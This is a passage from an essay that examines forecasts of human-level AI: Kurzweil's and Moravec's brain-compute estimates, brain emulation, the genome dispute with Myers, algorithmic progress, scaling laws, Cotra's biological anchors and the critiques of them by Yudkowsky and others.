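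He expected supercomputers to match the brain by 2010 and personal computers to match it by about 2020. The Foresight Institute, a nonprofit that promotes nanotechnology, quotes him predicting that by 2029 the average personal computer would be equivalent to 1,000 brains. Going from one brain to 1,000 in those nine years would require about ten doublings. At the long-run growth rate of 1.5 times a year, computing power would increase only 38-fold over the same period.

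The date of the Singularity comes from a further calculation. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near*, by a research group that studies AI forecasts, reconstructs it from the book:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy 10^17 calculations per second. If the world spends $1 trillion a year on computing, it will add 10^26 calculations per second each year, which is Kurzweil's figure for all living human brains together.
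- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 will buy 10^26. A year's spending will then buy a billion times the capacity of all human brains, and Kurzweil calls this the Singularity.

AI Impacts objects that the argument gives no reason for setting the threshold at a billion. Doubling humanity's total brainpower every year, as Kurzweil expected in the early 2030s, sounds disruptive enough. The calculation also requires computing per dollar to grow a billionfold in about 13 years, or double about every five months. If it grew by a factor of 1.5 each year, a billionfold increase would take 51 years.

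### What computers have reached

Supercomputers reached the speeds Kurzweil had predicted roughly on time. Roadrunner, at Los Alamos National Laboratory, passed 10^15 calculations per second in 2008, and Japan's K computer passed 10^16 in 2011. Neither machine could do what a person can. Kurzweil had allowed for this, writing that hardware was necessary but not sufficient and that software was even more important.

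In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Becker writes that personal computers generally do not do much more than a trillion (10^12) operations per second, a hundredth of Kurzweil's lowest estimate for the brain. That is about right for the main processor of an ordinary computer, but AI programs run mostly on graphics processors. *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* (Carlsmith, 2020) mentions the Nvidia V100, a graphics processor for data centres that did about 10^14 operations per second and cost about $10,000. Nvidia's RTX 5090, a gaming card launched in January 2025 at $1,999, does about the same at standard precision. A home computer with that card is a hundred times faster than Becker says and reaches Kurzweil's lowest estimate.

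Kurzweil's forecast for 2020 still failed for most of that range. At the V100's price, $1,000 bought about 10^13 operations per second in 2020. Gaming cards offered a few times more for the money, but most personal computers didn't have one. The 10^16 he used in his appendix is about 200 times what $1,000 buys at the RTX 5090's launch price. If performance per dollar grew by a factor of 1.5 a year, closing that gap would take another 13 years.

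The comparison also depends on what counts as a calculation. For the same gaming card, Nvidia advertises more than 3 × 10^15 operations per second, but this figure is for very short four-bit numbers and assumes that the program can skip half the operations. AI programs often work well with imprecise numbers, but nobody knows how much precision the brain's work requires.

### Emulating a brain and matching its abilities

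Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom considered a much wider range in *Whole Brain Emulation* (2008), a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Whole brain emulation means scanning a particular brain and running a copy of it as software. The computing power required depends on how much biological detail the copy needs. For each level of detail, they estimated the earliest year in which $1 million would buy enough computing power, assuming hardware kept improving at its past rate.

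| What the simulation tracks | Calculations per second | Year, ordinary computers | Year, supercomputers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 10^15 | 2023 | 2008 |
| Individual neurons firing | 10^18 | 2042 | 2019 |
| Electrical activity in each part of a neuron | 10^22 | 2068 | 2033 |
| Chemicals of the cell's metabolism | 10^25 | 2087 | 2044 |
| Proteins | 10^26 | 2093 | 2048 |
| Random behaviour of single molecules | 10^43 | 2201 | 2111 |

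According to AI Impacts (2015), participants in Sandberg and Bostrom's workshop favoured three levels of detail for emulating a brain, which would need 10^18, 10^22 and 10^25 FLOPS. Published estimates ranged from 10^12 to 10^28 FLOPS.

Becker cites this study as evidence that the brain's computing power could easily be ten million times greater than Kurzweil's upper limit of 10^19. The resulting figure, 10^26, corresponds to a simulation that tracks proteins, which is slightly above the highest level the workshop favoured. Sandberg and Bostrom themselves concluded that if simulating electrical activity is enough, human brain emulation should be possible before mid-century.

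Emulating a brain is also harder than matching its abilities. Moravec estimated that people do arithmetic more slowly than a computer running one instruction per second. By the estimates above, emulating someone doing long division would take at least 10^15 calculations per second, while a pocket calculator gets the same answer with a tiny fraction of that. Likewise, an AI would not have to copy a person's neurons to do that person's job.

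Carlsmith's report deals with abilities. He wrote it for Open Philanthropy, a funder that wanted to know when AI might match people, after consulting more than 30 experts. He used four methods:

- working out how much computing it takes to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what they do
- scaling up from a part of the brain whose job machines can already do, as Moravec had done
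- calculating an upper limit from the brain's energy supply and the least energy that physics allows for erasing a bit of information
- comparing how fast information moves through the brain and through computers, which he discussed only briefly.

He relied most on the first, which suggested that 10^13 to 10^17 calculations per second would be enough. He thought it more likely than not that 10^15 would be enough, and gave less than a 10% chance that more than 10^21 would be needed. These figures assume that the right software exists. The machine would also need enough memory and a way to move data quickly.

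The biggest uncertainty in how a neuron's inputs make it fire came from dendrites, the branches that receive those inputs. In the simplest model, adding up 1,000 inputs and determining whether the neuron fires takes 1,010 operations. If ten branches each process 100 of the inputs first, the total rises only to 1,120. But in 2020 David Beniaguev and colleagues needed a seven-layer artificial network to predict the behaviour of a detailed model of a single neuron. Carlsmith calculated that a brain of such neurons would take about 2 × 10^21 operations per second. He gave the result limited weight, partly because a smaller network might have worked and a brain may not need such precision from each cell.

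The neurobiologist Michael Hendricks told Becker that neurons are not interchangeable parts, and that simulating something enough like a person probably takes more computing power than society will produce for many decades. He and Carlsmith differ partly in where they start. Carlsmith noticed that some experts began with simple models and asked for evidence that more detail was necessary, while others began with the full complexity of the cell and wanted proof that a modeller could safely leave anything out. Neuroscientists know too little to settle how much detail is needed. They have had a map of the connections between the 302 neurons of the worm *C. elegans* since 1986, but when Carlsmith wrote, nobody had built a simulation that behaved like the real worm across a wide range of situations. Carlsmith, a philosopher by training, warned readers to treat his numbers as tentative.

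### How much an error changes the date

Because computing power grows exponentially, even a large error in estimating the brain's computing power has little effect on the predicted date when computers will match it. Sandberg and Bostrom remarked that exact numbers were unnecessary because a tenfold error adds only about five years. The delay would be longer if computing power grew more slowly.

| Error in the estimate | Delay if computing doubles every 18 months | Delay at 1.5 times a year | Delay at fourfold a year |
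|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 years | 6 years | 2 years |
| 1,000 | 15 years | 17 years | 5 years |
| 10,000 | 20 years | 23 years | 7 years |
| 10 million | 35 years | 40 years | 12 years |
| 10^16 | 80 years | 91 years | 27 years |

An error by a factor of 10,000 matches the width of Carlsmith's main range. A factor of ten million is the gap between the lowest and highest levels that the workshop favoured, and a factor of 10^16 covers every published estimate. The delays in the middle column are based on the long-run growth of computing power per dollar, and those in the last column on the recent growth of the largest AI training runs.

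Biologists can't refute a forecast like Kurzweil's just by showing that the brain is far more complicated than he thought. If matching it takes 10^26 calculations per second instead of 10^16, and computing power doubles every 18 months, personal computers would still match it, but in 2070 instead of the 2020 he predicted.

All of this assumes that growth continues. If computing power levels off at 100 times its present amount, a task that needs ten times the present amount is only slightly delayed, but one that needs 1,000 times never becomes possible. A forecast based on a low estimate of the brain's computing power can therefore still come true if the trend ends early, while one based on a high estimate requires decades of further growth. Even without a ceiling, assumptions about hardware can matter as much as the biology. In Sandberg and Bostrom's table, a simulation of the brain's electrical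 activity becomes affordable in 2033 or 2068, depending only on which computers they extrapolated from.

### The dispute over the genome

Kurzweil also made an argument about software, which led to his best-known clash with a biologist. He reasoned that the genome contains the design of the brain, so the genome's size limits how complicated that design can be. The human genome has 3 billion base pairs, which a computer can store in about 800 million bytes. Much of this is repetition, and Kurzweil said compression would reduce it to about 50 million bytes. He estimated that about half of the compressed data would describe the brain, and he equated that half with a million lines of code.

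Horgan quoted him in Scientific American as saying that, for this reason, the brain is "at least 100 million times simpler than it appears". Horgan replied that neuroscientists and geneticists had spent the past decade or two discovering deeper and deeper complexity.

In August 2010, after news reports of a talk by Kurzweil, the biologist P. Z. Myers attacked the argument in *Ray Kurzweil Does Not Understand the Brain*. Myers wrote that the genome contains the makings of molecular tools, along with rules for when a cell should produce them, but not a design for the brain. A brain develops as billions of cells respond to one another and to their surroundings. Myers described the genome as the data and the organism's development as the program.

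One of Myers's examples was RHEB, a protein of 184 amino acids that is active in the brain. By Kurzweil's figures, about 12 bytes of code would describe it. But biologists couldn't have worked out what RHEB does from its sequence alone. They learned it by changing the activity of one protein and measuring what happened to others. Myers predicted that in 2020 computers would still be unable to produce a complete description of an unknown protein's functions from its sequence. He was right, although that year DeepMind's AlphaFold program became able to predict the shapes of most proteins from their sequences, a problem Myers had mentioned as an unsolved first step.

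Kurzweil replied that he had expected scientists to understand the brain's basic principles within two decades, not one, and that he had never proposed to build a brain by decoding the genome. He had used the calculation as one of several arguments against people who thought that simulating the brain would take trillions of lines of code. He added that much of the brain's structure is repetitive. The cerebellum contains a module of four types of neuron repeated about ten billion times, and the cortex contains a more complex module repeated about a billion times.

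Myers (2010), in *Kurzweil still doesn’t understand the brain*, answered that you can't find a limit on the complexity of a plant by measuring the information in its seed, just as counting the transistors in an Intel chip doesn't tell you how much information is in Microsoft Word. He agreed that the cortex repeats similar elements, but said that each neuron has its own shape and connections, which the genome does not specify. He also complained that Kurzweil gave no measure of how much scientists knew about the brain or how much they still had to learn, so calling the growth of knowledge "exponential" could not yield a date.

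In a post for The NESS (2010), a sceptics' society, the neurologist Steven Novella agreed with Myers that the brain's design depends on interaction with the environment. But he thought that efforts to model the brain with computers were going well and would eventually succeed.

Each man was right about something. Information theorists measure the complexity of an object by the length of the shortest program that produces it. For a newborn's brain, that length is at most the sum of three things, apart from a small allowance for joining them together:

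genome + rules of chemistry and the cell + conditions in the womb.

Kurzweil counted only the information in the genome, not the basic laws of chemistry. Those laws may not take much space to write down, so the total could still be fairly small. But a program that grew a brain from them would have to follow individual molecules, which Sandberg and Bostrom estimate takes 10^43 calculations per second. A program that can run on a real computer has to replace the chemistry with shortcuts, and the length of the genome doesn't limit how many shortcuts it needs.

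Knowing a program's length also doesn't help much in finding it. There are 2^200,000,000 possible files of 25 million bytes. Engineers might have learned from Kurzweil's figure how much code to write, but not what to write or how long it would take.

Still, Kurzweil was right that a short program can produce something very complicated. For example, the programmer Andrej Karpathy published nanoGPT, which trains a small language model with about 600 lines of code. It relies on large software libraries, much as a genome relies on a cell, and most of the information in the trained model comes from its training text. Myers's point holds here too, because nobody could work out the model's abilities by measuring those 600 lines.

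This dispute looks like a good example of engineer's syndrome, because Kurzweil, an engineer, treated a genome as a compressed file and Myers, a biologist, told him that biology does not work like that. But the mistake, if it was one, did not require ignorance of the brain. According to Myers, the neuroscientist Terrence Sejnowski had agreed with Kurzweil that about a million lines of code might be enough, and Myers thought Sejnowski was wrong too.

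### The forecast for brain scanning

Kurzweil's plan for finding the software was to observe the brain in enough detail to work out how it operates. He wrote in 2005 that the resolution of noninvasive brain scanners was doubling about every year, and that databases of brain scans and models were growing at a similar rate. He expected that in the 2020s scientists would see all the relevant activity of neurons from inside the brain.

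A yearly doubling from 2005 to 2024 would have improved resolution more than 500,000-fold. Becker says that the best scans of living human brains in 2024 were not appreciably better than in 2000, and that no scanner can show individual synapses, or even groups of hundreds. Even if he slightly understates the progress, scanners have improved far less than Kurzweil predicted. Neuroscientists have done better with dead tissue. In 2024 the FlyWire project published a map of the connections between roughly 140,000 neurons in the brain of an adult fruit fly, but a human brain has over half a million times as many neurons.

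Kurzweil said in 2024 that safety concerns had delayed devices that connect brains to computers, and that scientists might soon test the devices on simulated brains instead. Becker points out that those simulations would require scans that nobody can yet make.

More detailed scans might not have been enough to understand the brain, though Kurzweil had assumed that understanding would closely follow better data. In an experiment that Carlsmith describes, Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording applied the standard methods of neuroscience to a simulation of the 6502, a simple microprocessor from the 1970s. They could observe and change any part of it. The methods revealed interesting patterns in the data but did not usefully explain how the chip processes information.

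### Whether AI has to wait for an understanding of the brain

Becker also doubts that the brain is a computer. He quotes the roboticist Rodney Brooks, who wrote in 2008 that people have compared the brain to a system of flowing liquids, a telephone exchange, an electronic computer and finally the World Wide Web. None of the earlier comparisons lasted, and Brooks saw no reason to expect the comparison with digital computers to last either. The zoologist Matthew Cobb adds that brains evolved over 500 million years, so there is little reason to think they work like machines that people design. They also develop in constant interaction with a body and its surroundings.

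This is a strong objection to a plan for copying the brain into a computer, but a weaker one to an estimate of how much computing it takes to do what a brain does. Carlsmith says that his figures don't depend on brains and computers being alike. He assumes only that enough calculations could perform the same tasks as a brain. Similarly, a weather service can calculate the path of a hurricane, although a hurricane isn't a computer.

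Cobb concluded that the singularity would remain science fiction for decades or centuries, because even the simplest brains are far more complex than any machine people can now imagine. Myers told Kurzweil that someone would have to do the hard work of reverse engineering the brain's software. Kurzweil agreed that this work was necessary and disagreed mainly about how long it would take.

Developers built today's AI systems without needing a scan of anyone's brain. A neural network borrows a rough idea from biology, that many simple connected units can learn by adjusting the strength of their connections. Engineers train the network on enormous amounts of data until it performs well. The trained systems can write software and prove theorems, although nobody has found out how a programmer's or a mathematician's brain does it. This counts against the claim that AI in general must wait for neuroscience.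 Training may still fail to produce some human ability until scientists understand how the brain produces it, but the critics have not identified such an ability and shown why training would fail.

Moravec came closer than Kurzweil to predicting this. He expected machines to learn most of what they knew from examples, and he thought that lack of computing power had held AI back. By his account, AI researchers worked with computers that ran about a million instructions per second from 1960 to 1990, while computers in general became 100,000 times more powerful. The machine-learning researcher Dettmers (2015) similarly writes that sound ideas about neural networks from the 1990s were unworkable on the slow computers of the time, and that progress was rapid once researchers could run them on graphics processors.

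Estimates of the brain's speed indicate when a computer could run a finished program as capable as a person, but training that program takes far more computing. Carlsmith gives the example of ResNet-152, an image-recognition network that uses about 10^10 calculations to classify one picture but took about 10^19 to train, a billion times as many. His colleague Ajeya Cotra used his estimates in a forecast of when developers could afford to train programs as capable as a person. She also had to estimate how much training it takes to reach a given level of ability, which cannot be worked out from the brain's speed.

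## From more computing to more ability

A forecaster who knew exactly how fast computers would be in 2045 would still have to work out what programs could do with that speed. Jaron Lanier, a computer scientist and pioneer of virtual reality, thought the predictions of Kurzweil and Moravec failed at this step. In *One Half a Manifesto*, published by Edge in 2000, he described a "reverse Moore's Law" in software: as processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, programs become slower and more bloated until they have used up the gain. He admitted this was a little unfair, because speech recognition and translation had improved and engineers could run larger databases. But he thought the core techniques of programming had fallen behind the hardware.

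Lanier saw no evidence that Moore's law would improve computers fast enough to overcome these problems without new intellectual achievements. He wondered whether software is unwieldy only because people make mistakes, or because it is unwieldy by nature. He later narrowed his objection in Edge's *The Central Metaphor of Everything*. He said that Moore's law applies to things with simple connections to their surroundings, and that people go wrong when they extend it to things with complicated connections.

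Kurzweil's counterexample was dictation software. In *The Singularity Is Near* he wrote that a program with a 1,000-word vocabulary cost $5,000 in 1985, while one with a 100,000-word vocabulary cost $50 in 2000, which is 10,000 times as many words per dollar. But a faster processor can search a longer list of words, and a program that sells in large numbers can be cheap, so the example doesn't show how much the software itself had improved.

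### How fast algorithms improve

Researchers separate software progress from hardware progress by choosing a fixed task and working out how much less computing a newer program needs to do it. The mathematician Martin Grötschel did this for a production-planning problem. With the computers and methods of 1988, solving it would have taken 82 years. By 2003 it took about a minute, which is 43 million times faster. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000.

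Algorithms have improved this much for few problems. In *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (2013), Katja Grace looked at six areas, including chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers, and found that better algorithms had typically contributed 50% to 100% as much as better hardware. In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?* (2021), Yash Sherry and Neil Thompson traced 113 families of algorithms through textbooks and research papers. About half had improved little or not at all, while 14% had improved so much that people could use them in new ways. Lanier's complaint therefore fits many kinds of software, though some algorithms have stayed the same only because they were already close to the best possible.

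Neural network algorithms have improved quickly. In 2020 Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI calculated that matching AlexNet, an image-recognition network, took 44 times less computing in 2019 than in 2012. In *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues used more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 to estimate that the computing needed for a given performance had halved about every eight months, a 2.8-fold improvement each year. Their 95% confidence interval for the halving time was 5 to 14 months. In another version of the paper they gave a 90% interval of 2 to 22 months, which means an improvement of between 1.5-fold and 64-fold a year. At the slow end of that range, algorithms would be improving no faster than hardware.

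*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses scores on many tests, which a statistical model converts to a single scale of ability. In simplified form, the model is

ability = k × ln(compute) + b,

where k measures how much extra compute helps and b measures the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, developers can reach the same ability with e^(Δb/k) times less compute. With k estimated from Meta's first LLaMA models, k = 0.18 and Δb = 0.30, so the gain is about fivefold a year. The LLaMA 2 models give k = 0.20, Δb = 0.26 and a gain of about fourfold. The 95% interval for the fourfold estimate runs from 1, which means no progress, to 10. A small k also makes the algorithms look better, because the model has to credit them with whatever improvement the extra compute cannot explain.

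A public contest gives a cleaner measurement, though on a very small scale. Competitors try to set speed records for training a language model with 124 million adjustable settings to a fixed standard, always on the same eight processors. *Evidence on AI R&D progress from nanogpt* counts 77 records by 36 contributors between May 2024 and March 2026, which cut the time from 45 minutes to 1.43. This 31-fold speed-up, about 6.5-fold a year, came entirely from software. At least one of the contest's inventions, a training method called Muon, has since been used for large commercial models. But most of the techniques that speed up a 90-second run may be useless in a training run lasting months.

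### Whether the gains depend on scale

Forecasters usually multiply improvements in algorithms by growth in compute. The product is effective compute, the amount of computing a developer would need to get the same result with the old algorithms. Genewein and colleagues multiply 1.5 for better hardware, 2.5 for higher spending and 3 for better algorithms to get 11.25, which they round down to tenfold growth a year.

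This multiplication assumes that a better algorithm saves the same proportion of compute at every scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), by Hans Gundlach and colleagues, tests that assumption. Ho and colleagues had estimated a total gain of about 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed modern techniques from small models one at a time and found that those techniques accounted for less than a tenfold gain. Most of the rest seemed to come from the move from the older LSTM design to the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM grows with the size of the training run.

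Suppose that an old design's error falls in proportion to C^(−0.05), where C is the compute, and a new design's falls in proportion to C^(−0.06). To match the new design at compute C, the old one needs compute proportional to C^1.2, so the ratio of the two grows as C^0.2. Every tenfold increase in compute multiplies the new design's efficiency advantage by 1.6, and a millionfold increase multiplies it by 16, without any further invention. Someone who compared the small models of one decade with the large models of the next would count this gain as algorithmic progress.

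If Gundlach and colleagues are right, the growth of algorithms depends partly on the growth of compute, so a company that could no longer afford bigger training runs would also lose part of the gain from better algorithms. Parker Whitfill had argued earlier in 2025 that correcting for the link between scale and measured efficiency might reduce the 22,000-fold estimate by a factor of about ten. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* assumes that scale makes no difference, because there was too little data to test whether it does.

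In *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a LessWrong contributor points out that Gundlach's team removed only six techniques in its small experiments. The contributor lists many others that the Chinese models DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 use, such as splitting a network into hundreds of specialised parts and activating only a few for each word. Gundlach's team had used other research to estimate the effect of techniques it did not test, but several on the contributor's list are too recent to have affected a figure that stops in 2023. The experiments are therefore better evidence about the past decade than about the current rate.

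### Scaling laws

A language model learns by predicting the next token, a word or part of a word, in an enormous collection of text. Researchers call this stage pretraining. If the model gave the correct token a probability p, its loss on that token is −ln p, which is zero for a confident correct prediction and grows as the right answer becomes more of a surprise. The average over a body of text that the model has not seen is its pretraining loss. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Jared Kaplan and colleagues, then mostly at OpenAI, found that this loss falls as a power law:

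L = aC^(−α),

where C is the compute used in training and a and α are constants. With the best choice of model size, α was about 0.05. The equation gives the compute needed to halve the loss:

(C₂/C₁)^(−0.05) = 1/2, so C₂/C₁ = 2^(1/0.05) = 2^20 ≈ 1,050,000.

Halving the loss requires about a million times as much compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, that increase takes six years. If only the compute in the largest training runs grows, at its recent rate of fourfold a year, it takes ten years. At the long-run rate of hardware improvement, it takes 34 years.

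Even this is too optimistic for ordinary text, which no model can predict perfectly because a person might finish the same sentence in several ways. Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind therefore added a constant to the formula in 2022, and estimated that on their data the loss could never fall below 1.69. By that estimate, a model with a loss of 2.0 can improve by at most 0.31, however much compute it gets.

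Critics and forecasters can both cite this law. It gives forecasters a measured relation between computing power and a program's performance, which Kurzweil did not have, and the relation held over many orders of magnitude. But the returns diminish steeply, since each equal percentage cut in the loss requires several times as much compute as the one before.

### Why lower loss is not the same as more intelligence

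A language model's loss is an imperfect measure of its usefulness. Most tokens are easy to guess, so a model that improves slightly on the few that require reasoning may become far more useful while its average loss hardly changes. A model could also reduce its loss by learning trivia, without becoming much more useful.

Loss also doesn't measure anything that happens after pretraining. Developers now train their models further with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks such as mathematics problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. Kaplan (2026), now chief science officer of Anthropic, stresses this limitation in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. In *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, the Chinese news site IT之家 reports his figures for four OpenAI models, with scores from Anthropic's version of an index that combines many tests of ability.

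| Model | Pretraining loss | Ability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o3 are almost equally good at predicting text, yet their ability scores differ by 22 points. GPT-4.5 is the best of the four at predicting text but ranks third in ability, so a forecast based on loss alone would have put the models in the wrong order.

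A different problem with tests of ability is that their units are partly a matter of choice. In *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (2022), Neil Thompson, Shuning Ge and Gabriel Manso compared computing power with results in chess, Go, weather prediction, protein folding and oil exploration. They found that computing power explained between 49% and 94% of the improvement. In each field, roughly linear gains in performance required exponential growth in computing power.

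Critics of Kurzweil can cite this as strong evidence. If computing power doubles every two years and each doubling adds the same amount of ability, ability grows at a constant rate instead of accelerating. It won't keep up even that rate if computing power stops growing exponentially.

How much a linear gain matters depends on the scale, though. In chess's Elo rating system, a player rated 400 points above an opponent is expected to score about ten times as much as the opponent, and a player rated 800 points above, about a hundred times as much. Linear growth in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of winning, and anyone could plot the same games either way. Chess computers, whose Elo ratings rose along a straight line, also passed the best human player in the 1990s and kept improving. Linear progress rules out an explosion on the chosen scale, but machines can still overtake people.

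Genewein and colleagues accept that as effective compute grows exponentially, ability might grow linearly, exponentially or anywhere in between. Past loss and test scores give no general rule for converting one to the other, so a forecaster needs another way to decide how much compute is enough.

### Cotra's biological anchors

Carlsmith's colleague Ajeya Cotra made the most thorough attempt to do this. In her 2020 draft report, *Forecasting TAI with Biological Anchors*, she estimated when "transformative" AI would become affordable, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did.

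She began with Carlsmith's estimate that 10^15 calculations per second would probably be enough to match the brain, and assumed that an artificial system would need about ten times as many. She then estimated in several ways how much computing it would take to train such a system with the algorithms of 2020, and gave each estimate a probability.

| Anchor | What training would have to match | Weight |
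|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | The computing a brain does from birth to about age 32, or 10^24 calculations | 5% |
| Short horizon | A brain-sized network that learns from tasks lasting seconds or minutes | 20% |
| Medium horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting from minutes to days | 30% |
| Long horizon | The same network, with tasks lasting from days to years | 15% |
| Genome | A network with about as many settings as the human genome has bytes | 10% |
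| Evolution | All the computing that animals' nervous systems have done, or 10^41 calculations | 10% |
| None of these | More than any of the anchors suggests | 10% |

For the three horizon anchors, the calculation is

training compute = F × D × H,

where F is the number of calculations the network does per second of experience, D is the number of examples it needs and H is the length of each example in seconds. Cotra estimated D from scaling laws, which relate the amount of data to the size of the network. H was much harder to estimate. If a system can learn to run a company by predicting the next word, H is about a second. If it has to try out a business strategy and wait to see whether it works, H could be a year, and training takes 30 million times as much compute.

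She then estimated how much computing a developer could afford. She assumed that computing power per dollar would double every two and a half years, that better algorithms would halve the compute required every two to three years, and that spending on the largest training run would reach $1 billion by 2025 and then double every two years up to 1% of US output. She also capped improvements in hardware and algorithms.

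This example for 2050 uses round numbers from the middle of her ranges. A dollar bought about 10^17 calculations in 2020. Twelve doublings by 2050 raise that to 4 × 10^20. If 1% of US output is then $400 billion, a developer who spends that much can buy 1.6 × 10^32 calculations. If better algorithms halve the computation needed twelve times, these are equivalent to about 7 × 10^35 calculations with 2020 algorithms. That is hundreds of billions of times the lifetime anchor but only a hundred-thousandth of the evolution anchor.

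For each year, Cotra added up the weights of the requirements that a developer could meet. The resulting probability passed one half in about 2050.

### Yudkowsky's objection

The fiercest criticism came from Eliezer Yudkowsky. His *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines: The Trick That Never Works*, posted on LessWrong in December 2021, presents a series of imagined conversations with forecasters, from Moravec in 1988 to Open Philanthropy in 2020. Each forecaster picks a quantity in biology, estimates when computers will match it, and predicts a date for AGI.

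Yudkowsky replies that evolution and engineers solve problems in different ways and use different amounts of resources. He observes that the brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would conclude that AGI will arrive once engineers can supply a computer with 20 watts. The number of calculations the brain does seems more relevant, but a forecaster can't use it without knowing how efficiently the first AGI will turn calculations into thought compared with a brain. That efficiency depends on methods nobody has invented yet, and someone who knew enough about them to calculate it would be close to building the AGI.

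He also doubted that Cotra's calculations had much influence on the date she reached. According to a joke he called Platt's law, after the writer Charles Platt, every forecast puts human-level AI 30 years away. Cotra's 2020 report gave a median date of about 2050.

Yudkowsky accuses the forecasters of mistaking a curve of computing power for knowledge of how minds work. Myers and Becker make the same complaint about Kurzweil, yet Yudkowsky is one of the people they accuse of engineer's syndrome. Becker takes the weakness of the extrapolation as a reason to doubt that superintelligence is coming, while Yudkowsky took it as a reason to distrust the date and thought that 2050 was probably too late. The objection itself supports neither conclusion, since a bad argument that superintelligence will arrive in 2050 is not evidence against its arriving in 2030.

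Holden Karnofsky, who led Open Philanthropy's work on the subject, answered later that month. He thought the report helped to put rough bounds on the date, rather than forecast it precisely, because it estimated when developers could afford to build transformative AI by training very large networks, without any deep new understanding. AI would arrive sooner if somebody found a cleverer method. The reply has some force, because the same ignorance that makes one biological estimate worthless can justify a spread of estimates from 10^24 to 10^41. But the forecast then depends heavily on the weights Cotra gave those estimates, which were her own judgements.

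### Which of Cotra's inputs were wrong

In August 2022, Cotra moved her median to about 2040. By then she gave more weight to short horizons and thought AI might transform the world by automating AI research before it could do everything else.

Her growth rates look too low when set beside the estimates of Genewein and colleagues.

| Factor | Cotra's assumption, growth per year | Recent estimate |
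|---|---|---|
| Computing power per dollar | 1.3 times | 1.5 times |
| Spending | 1.4 times after 2025 | 2.5 times |
| Algorithms | about 1.3 times | about 3 times |
| All three together | about 2.5 times | about 10 times |

Effective compute takes 30 years to grow a trillionfold at 2.5 times a year, and 12 years at ten times a year. This comparison exaggerates her error on spending, because she expected spending to rise much faster before 2025 than afterwards. The largest discrepancy is in algorithmic progress. Hernandez and Brown had already published a halving time of 16 months when she was writing, but she assumed that progress would be slower on a goal nobody had reached than on a test researchers were trying to beat. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the blogger Scott Alexander also identified algorithmic progress as her main mistake.

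The anchors are harder to check. According to Kaplan's figures in IT之家, most of the Claude models Anthropic released in 2026 took fewer than 10^26 calculations to train. That is at most 100 times the lifetime anchor, to which Cotra gave a weight of 5%. Even if we adjust for six years of algorithms improving threefold a year, the total is only about 7 × 10^28 calculations at 2020 standards, far below what she expected a brain-sized network to need. These models write software and solve research problems in mathematics, but they haven't yet transformed the economy as her definition requires. If their successors do so with only a little more compute, her main anchors will have been far too high, as Yudkowsky's argument allowed. But if some crucial ability needs training on tasks that last months, the anchors with longer horizons may still prove right.

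Errors of this kind are easy to miss until years later. In the RAND report *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) recommend that people independent of the forecasters test the central assumptions of such models and compare their predictions with events as they happen. They also point out that the field has no record of settled AGI forecasts from which to judge a method's accuracy.

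### Aschenbrenner's straight lines

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, dispensed with the brain. In *Situational Awareness* (June 2024) he used earlier AI models as his standard. GPT-2, from 2019, was in his judgement about as capable as a preschooler, and GPT-4, from 2023, was about as capable as a smart high-school student. He attributed the improvement to three things:

- compute, which was growing by about half an order of magnitude (a factor of three) a year
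- algorithms, which were adding about as much again
- "unhobbling", his name for changes that let a model use abilities it already has, such as giving it tools or time to reason.

Together, more computing power and better algorithms multiply effective compute by ten each year. Aschenbrenner expected a gain of roughly 100,000-fold between 2023 and 2027, about as large as the gain from GPT-2 to GPT-4. He thought another jump of that size, starting from a system at the level of a smart high-school student, would lead to one that could do the work of an AI researcher. He wrote that believing this "just requires believing in straight lines on a graph."

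Aschenbrenner compares neural networks with other neural networks, which avoids Yudkowsky's objection. But the straight line on his graph plots effective compute, and the school ages are his impressions. GPT-4 knew more law than any high-school student and made mistakes that a child would not. By the scaling law, a 100,000-fold increase in effective compute reduces loss by 44%, since 100,000^(−0.05) = 0.56. The formula does not relate that reduction to doctorate-level ability. He also expected much of the improvement to come from unhobbling, for which he had no measured rate.

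Soon after he published, pretraining appeared to stall. Understanding AI's *It's the end of pretraining as we know it* (December 2024) cites reports by Bloomberg and The Information that recent large training runs had disappointed OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. OpenAI's next big model improved on GPT-4 by much less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. The newsletter SemiAnalysis disagreed that pretraining had stalled, reporting that Anthropic's largest model had performed well and that the company was using it to improve a smaller one. Outsiders could not tell who was right, because the companies did not publish their models' losses.

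### The 2026 break in pretraining loss

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reported the loss (also called log-perplexity) of the company's models on a sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. GPT-3.5, the basis of the original ChatGPT, scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. A later model, with a loss of about 0.76, began to produce groundbreaking results on open mathematical problems. If these are natural logarithms, as is usual, the probability that a model typically gave to the correct token rose from 37% for GPT-3.5 to 47% for the later model. That looks like a very small difference between a chatbot and a machine that does original mathematics.

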